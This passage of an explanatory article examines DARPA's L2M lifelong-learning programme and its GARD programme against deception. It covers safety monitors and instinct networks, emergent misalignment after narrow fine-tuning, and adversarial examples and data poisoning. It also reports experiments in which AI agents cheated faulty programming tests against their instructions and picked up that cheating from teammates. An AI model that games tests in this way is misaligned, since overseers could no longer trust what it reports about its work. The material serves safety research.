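The systems were much better at using old knowledge on new tasks than at keeping it intact. Of 18 configurations, including early and deliberately altered versions, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer and only 3 met it for retention. The paper gives two totals for thresholds met across all measures, 52 of 90 in the text and 45 of 85 in a table caption, both a little over half.

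Very high ratios can be misleading, since a system that improves from 2 points to 20 out of 100 has a forward transfer of 10 and is still poor at the task. Results also varied widely between runs. The Pennsylvania system's retention of 4.4 had a standard deviation of 11.3, so it is not clearly above zero. Its progress is more convincing, since an early version scored −60.1 before the team switched to methods designed to prevent forgetting.

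When the StarCraft system replayed internal activity, retention improved from −5.68 to −3.05 and the results varied less, but the system still forgot. In a separate experiment, letting it detect changes in its surroundings, instead of consolidating its memories on a fixed schedule, improved retention from −5.68 to −0.53, though with a large margin of error. Knowing when to learn, the fourth capability on Siegelmann's list, may matter as much as the method of replay.

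The driving system came closest to Siegelmann's car example. HRL called it the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture, although it was software that learned with a standard training algorithm. It controlled a simulated car or motorcycle in traffic, in either the correct or the opposite lane, and easily outperformed the single-task experts. When the tasks alternated in short blocks, retention fell to −2.21.

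HRL then cut one mechanism that protects old knowledge to a tenth of its strength. In matched runs, average retention rose from −2.73 to 0.26, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, while sample efficiency fell by about half. The team had expected strong protection to do harm here, because it preserves skills the system has only half learned. The results are good evidence that a driving program can learn several tasks in sequence with little forgetting, but not that it can do so in snow or on real roads.

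The evaluation has two gaps that matter for Siegelmann's argument. First, it compared lifelong learners with experts that each learned one task, whereas the realistic alternative is usually a frozen system trained on all the tasks together. Baker and colleagues mention that other researchers compare against such a system, but they did not do so themselves. Second, they chose not to measure the computing resources used, although their own definition of lifelong learning requires a system to work with limited resources. A sixth measure, of how quickly a system recovers after a change, proved unusable, partly because some systems never fully recovered.

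### "Something never done before"

In 2020 Siegelmann told UMass Amherst that L2M had "demonstrated actual learning – something never done before". Several systems did improve from one task to the next in the evaluations, which supports the claim of learning. The claim that this had never been done before is wrong if it means that no machine had learned during use. Microsoft built Tay to do so in 2016, and Baker and colleagues cite research from the 1990s on transferring skills and avoiding forgetting.

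A narrower and more plausible claim is that L2M was the first programme to combine so many methods in complete systems and measure them on a common scale across such different tasks. Even this is hard to confirm from the evaluation, which was designed to diagnose each system's strengths and weaknesses, not to rank it against earlier work. DARPA's *L2M* page now lists the programme as complete.

### ANT

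Siegelmann's later work turned to the energy that neural networks use. In June 2026 her university, UMass Amherst, announced Asynchronous Neural Turing networks (ANT) in *Next-Gen AI Can Learn Continuously While Consuming a Fraction of the Computing*. According to the announcement, today's deep networks update their units together, in step with a global clock, whether or not the task requires it. ANT removes the clock and updates only the units needed at each step. If a step needs 20 of 1,000 units, the other 980 can stay unchanged.

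Engineers had already tried to save energy with spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses at different times, but Siegelmann says that the methods for training them are far inferior to those for ordinary deep networks. The university reports that ANT keeps the mathematical properties that make deep networks easy to train. It also says that ANT can reduce energy use "by orders of magnitude", but gives no measurements. Siegelmann claims that ANT can "in principle" match the computing power of conventional computers and modern deep networks, but not that it can exceed it.

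According to the announcement's text, the clock has been removed and the team is now working to expand ANT's capabilities for continual, real-time learning. This is more cautious than the headline's promise of AI that can learn continuously.

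## Keeping a learning system safe and hard to deceive

A car that keeps learning on the road changes its behaviour after its makers have tested it, and people may try to fool it. Siegelmann's calls for safe and robust AI cover both problems, as well as new conditions such as snow. A system can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

Coping with new conditions means, for instance, recognising a stop sign under snow. Siegelmann was referring to this when she told Federal News Network in 2020 that L2M was "a very robust type of AI". Resisting deception means recognising a stop sign that somebody has altered to mislead the car. This was the aim of GARD. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Siegelmann said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". Behaving acceptably while changing means that a car that has just learned about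 snow still stops at clean signs. Siegelmann's 2018 slides list this as "safety and monitoring", the fifth core capability of an L2M system.

Learning to drive in snow does not prepare a self-driving car for a malicious sticker, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. For this reason, DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, excluded research on general resistance to noise.

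### L2M's safety requirement

In the 2017 announcement, DARPA asked for L2M systems that would learn within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". It also asked for ways to monitor a system's behaviour, restrict how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary.

The game program described earlier shows why a learning system needs such safeguards. It could pass every test on the bright screen, but learning on the dim one makes it forget that skill, so the test results no longer describe it. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, warn that an agent may also forget how to avoid hazards when it retrains on a new task. They add that many systems learn by trying random actions, which a car in traffic cannot do safely.

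Their university, the IT University of Copenhagen, supplied HRL Laboratories' L2M team with a remedy, an "instinct" network that guards the part of the system that is learning. Grbic and Risi's version works in three steps:

1. They train a policy, the network that chooses actions, on a task without hazards.
2. They freeze that policy, add hazards, and train the instinct network to keep the agent out of them. This happens in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm.
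3. They freeze the instinct network and attach it to a new, untrained policy, which learns a different task under its protection.

The instinct network receives the action that the policy proposes, along with data on the surroundings. It produces an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out a mixture of the two actions:

final action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

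Suppose there is a hazard ahead and the policy outputs a forward speed of 10. If the instinct network outputs −2 (backward) and sets m, the weight on the policy's action, to 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent backs away slowly. In open space m should be close to 1, so that the policy's action is almost unchanged. During training, the instinct network receives more reward the less it interferes, but inside a hazard the reward for a step becomes a penalty 99 times as large.

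HRL's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), states that safety violations fell by a factor of about 10,000 compared with a standard learning agent. The detailed results are good but less dramatic. In one task, the agent, a dot moving on a flat surface, avoided hazards almost completely. In the other, it still entered some hazards, and it moved more cautiously and scored slightly lower than unprotected agents.

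The policy cannot unlearn these instincts, because the instinct network is frozen. But Siegelmann's criticism of frozen systems then applies to that network. Grbic and Risi assume that hazards stay the same from one task to the next, so the network could miss a new kind of hazard. This is a smaller weakness than freezing the car's whole driving system, since the things a car must not hit change less than the situations in which it might hit them. The network still has to recognise the hazard, however, and the Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe never correctly classified her.

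HRL also developed reflexes for a driving system. A model of the car's surroundings predicts what will happen next, and when its predictions suggest danger, the system takes a short sequence of actions to reach a safer state. According to Pilly, reflexes prevented about 70% of collisions with surprise obstacles in simulated driving, compared with 25% for random responses and none for an agent that had trained on empty roads. Both are weak baselines, and a comparison with ordinary automatic braking would have been more informative.

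Pilly also suggests using reflexes to check software updates. For example, a car might drive on country roads for months and then receive new software that engineers tested in a city. The car's own model, which has learned the local conditions, would predict the result of each action the new software chose, and the reflexes would take over if the model predicted an emergency. This would be just as useful for a fleet that engineers retrain centrally. Pilly presents the idea as a proposal and only outlines a possible demonstration.

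*Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)*, by Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues on Teledyne's team (2022), describes a system that monitors its own uncertainty to assess its performance and adapt only under suitable conditions. The monitoring was meant to let the system learn "without external intervention", so it does little to help a person step in.

L2M's common evaluation provides little evidence about safety, because none of its five measures counts safety violations. In HRL's first driving test, the score rose by 1 for each metre of progress and fell by 5 for a collision. A collision also ended the run, but a system that learns from such a score treats a crash as a penalty rather than a fixed limit. HRL later built both safety components, the reflexes and the instinct network, into its full driving system, but left them out of its last evaluation, which used a simple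 grid world. The grid world had no braking response for the reflexes to use, and the test allowed no advance training for the instinct network.

### When further training changes more than intended

The instinct network guards against hazards that engineers have identified in advance. Further training can also change a language model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on something as narrow as insecure computer code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

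The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with openly available weights, on risky financial data. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The researchers then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. Two versions of this method made it more honest than the original model, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned.

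Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment affects a broad range of questions, but some much more than others. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. A model's internal activity before the fine-tuning did help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A monitor might use such signals to decide what to test first.

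These experiments do not show that ordinary experience would have the same effect, because the researchers chose the training data to cause trouble. A car learning about ice is also very different from a chatbot learning to give reckless advice. But developers have little control over what people show a system that learns in public, as Microsoft found with Tay. The results show that testing a system only on its new skill is not enough.

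This complicates Siegelmann's argument that retraining does not scale. Engineers who retrain one program for 1,000 cars have one new program to test, but if each car learns separately, they have 1,000 programs to test, and each may change again the next day. They could automate many of the tests and put a monitor in each car to catch some failures, but the fleet's safety would then depend heavily on those monitors.

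Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical devices, must undergo an assessment before it goes on sale and another after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, the resulting changes do not count as a substantial modification as long as the company determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The company must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that the system's biased outputs feed into its later inputs.

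An insulin pump that adjusts its doses within a documented range could fit this rule well. The rule would be harder to apply to a machine meant to handle situations nobody anticipated, which is the kind Siegelmann wanted. L2M's "predetermined" limits involve the same trade-off, because engineers can vouch for a learning system only to the extent that they can describe in advance how it may change.

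DARPA's requirement therefore sets out sensible safeguards, but they only partly address the objection that learning can undo safe behaviour. HRL showed in simulation that a fixed guard can protect a learner from known physical hazards. Such a guard would not, however, detect that a language model had begun to give bad advice on a subject nobody had thought to test.

### Cheating learned from teammates

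Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

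In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still went on to cheat. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

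This was in-context learning, since every agent's weights were fixed and only the text in front of it changed. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session removed most of the effect, which is an advantage over learning that changes the weights. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Vaid, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), notes that it can also spread to unrelated tasks when a model learns it in training. A new session would not help then, because the behavior is in the weights.

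Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they do not measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary use. They do show that testing an agent alone can poorly predict how it will behave in a team, even if its weights have not changed. Monitoring and limits therefore matter for frozen language models as well as for the learning machines that Siegelmann proposed.

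### Adversarial examples

Vaid's agents picked up bad behaviour without anyone trying to deceive them. GARD dealt with deliberate attacks, mainly those that use adversarial examples. Suppose a model f correctly gives the answer y for an input x. An adversarial example is a changed input, x + δ, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, although ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size by some chosen measure, and ε is the largest size allowed. ε should be small enough that y is still the right answer.

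Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. For example, a program might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by 1 or −1, add the results and report a stop sign if the total is above 0. If the total for one photo is 50, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 100, to −50, and the program no longer reports a stop sign. A person would probably see no difference. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also combine many small signals.

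In the standard illustration, a machine-learning system read a visually altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, though people recognised the sign easily. One of Siegelmann's own examples, which she gave to Communications of the ACM, is an AI system that mistook a tank covered with tiny pictures of cows for a herd of cows.

A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest alone, so a defence against tiny changes to every pixel may not work against it. In its call for proposals, DARPA described adversarial training as promising but slow. This method teaches a model to give correct answers despite the worst small changes, but DARPA said it protected only against changes that were small by the measure of size chosen beforehand.

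### What GARD set out to do

GARD aimed to develop a theory of which systems can be defended and how, create defences that work against broad classes of attack, and build a testbed for comparing them in realistic scenarios. DARPA planned to begin with images and move on to video, audio and combinations of sensors. Siegelmann took the immune system as a model because it "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack" and so responds better next time.

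This analogy connects GARD with L2M, since an immune system keeps learning. The call for proposals also argued that a defence which adapts to new attacks is much more robust than a fixed one. But learning also lets attackers "poison" a system by slipping misleading examples into its training data. In Siegelmann's example, doctored pictures of Wonder Woman in distinctive glasses teach a system to identify anyone wearing such glasses as the superhero. An attacker has to reach a frozen system's training data before training ends, but can try to poison a system at any time if it learns from everything it encounters. L2M therefore makes GARD's task harder, and a learning car would need a way to decide which experiences to trust.

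DARPA measured a defence mainly by how much of the lost accuracy it restored:

score = (accuracy with defence − accuracy without defence) ÷ (accuracy with no attack − accuracy without defence)

Both accuracies, with and without the defence, are measured under attack. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. A defence that raises accuracy under attack to 66% restores 56 of the 80 lost percentage points and scores 0.7. DARPA wanted image defences to score above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. In this example, a score of 0.95 would mean 86% accuracy under attack, so a defence that met the final target could still let some attacks succeed.

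GARD also used only published attacks, including any that appeared while the programme was running. A high score would therefore be little evidence of how a system would handle attacks nobody had yet invented. Siegelmann's demand for machine learning that is "incapable of being deceived" went well beyond what the programme could have demonstrated.

### GARD's results

Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, took over GARD shortly before the research began. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a set of free tools from the programme:

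- Armory, a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, which existed before GARD and which the programme expanded.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical attacks on systems that detect objects.
- Teaching material from Google Research, with deliberately flawed defences on which people can practise finding faults.

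The last item reflects a common failure. DARPA said researchers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that minor variations defeated it.

Draper was more cautious than Siegelmann about what defences could achieve. He told Communications of the ACM that there was very likely "no silver bullet" and that the aim was to make systems very difficult to fool. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, an interview from GARD's last full year, he said he did not expect any single defence to stay perfect forever, but hoped a community of developers would keep producing new ones and distributing them quickly. He also said that a more robust system is usually slightly less accurate.

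The testbed was the clearest success of GARD's three objectives. Draper said people were getting better at defending systems and at evaluating them, but the theory still had "a long way to go". Encryption experts can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, and AI had no equivalent. DefenseScoop (2024) reported plans to hand GARD's technology to other parts of the Defense Department that year, as the programme ended.

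Later tests support Draper's caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 12 of the language-model defences they examined, most of them in more than 90% of attempts.

Siegelmann told Communications of the ACM that this weakness is intrinsic to deep learning, because all deep networks learn essentially the same way, by passing errors back through their layers. She would give up deep learning where security matters and have systems choose their own questions, so that users could not mislead them with selected examples. This might make poisoning harder, but it would not obviously help a trained system recognize an altered stop sign. According to the same article, all machine-learning tools can be deceived, so it is doubtful that abandoning deep networks would be enough.

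Siegelmann also rejects explainable AI, one of the remedies in DARPA's third wave. She called it "the easiest thing to trick", because people train the network to give explanations that will convince them. That is a good reason not to rely on a system's account of itself, but engineers can still use explanations as clues and check them by other means.

### Wider risks from AI

In these interviews, slides and DARPA statements, Siegelmann discusses systems that fail in new conditions and people who attack them, but not how governments should regulate AI, whether people might lose control of it, or what goals advanced systems might have. When her interviewer at Federal News Network raised the safety of autonomous weapons and the need to audit their decisions, she said these had been part of the effort, then described GARD. None of this is evidence of a view on the wider questions.
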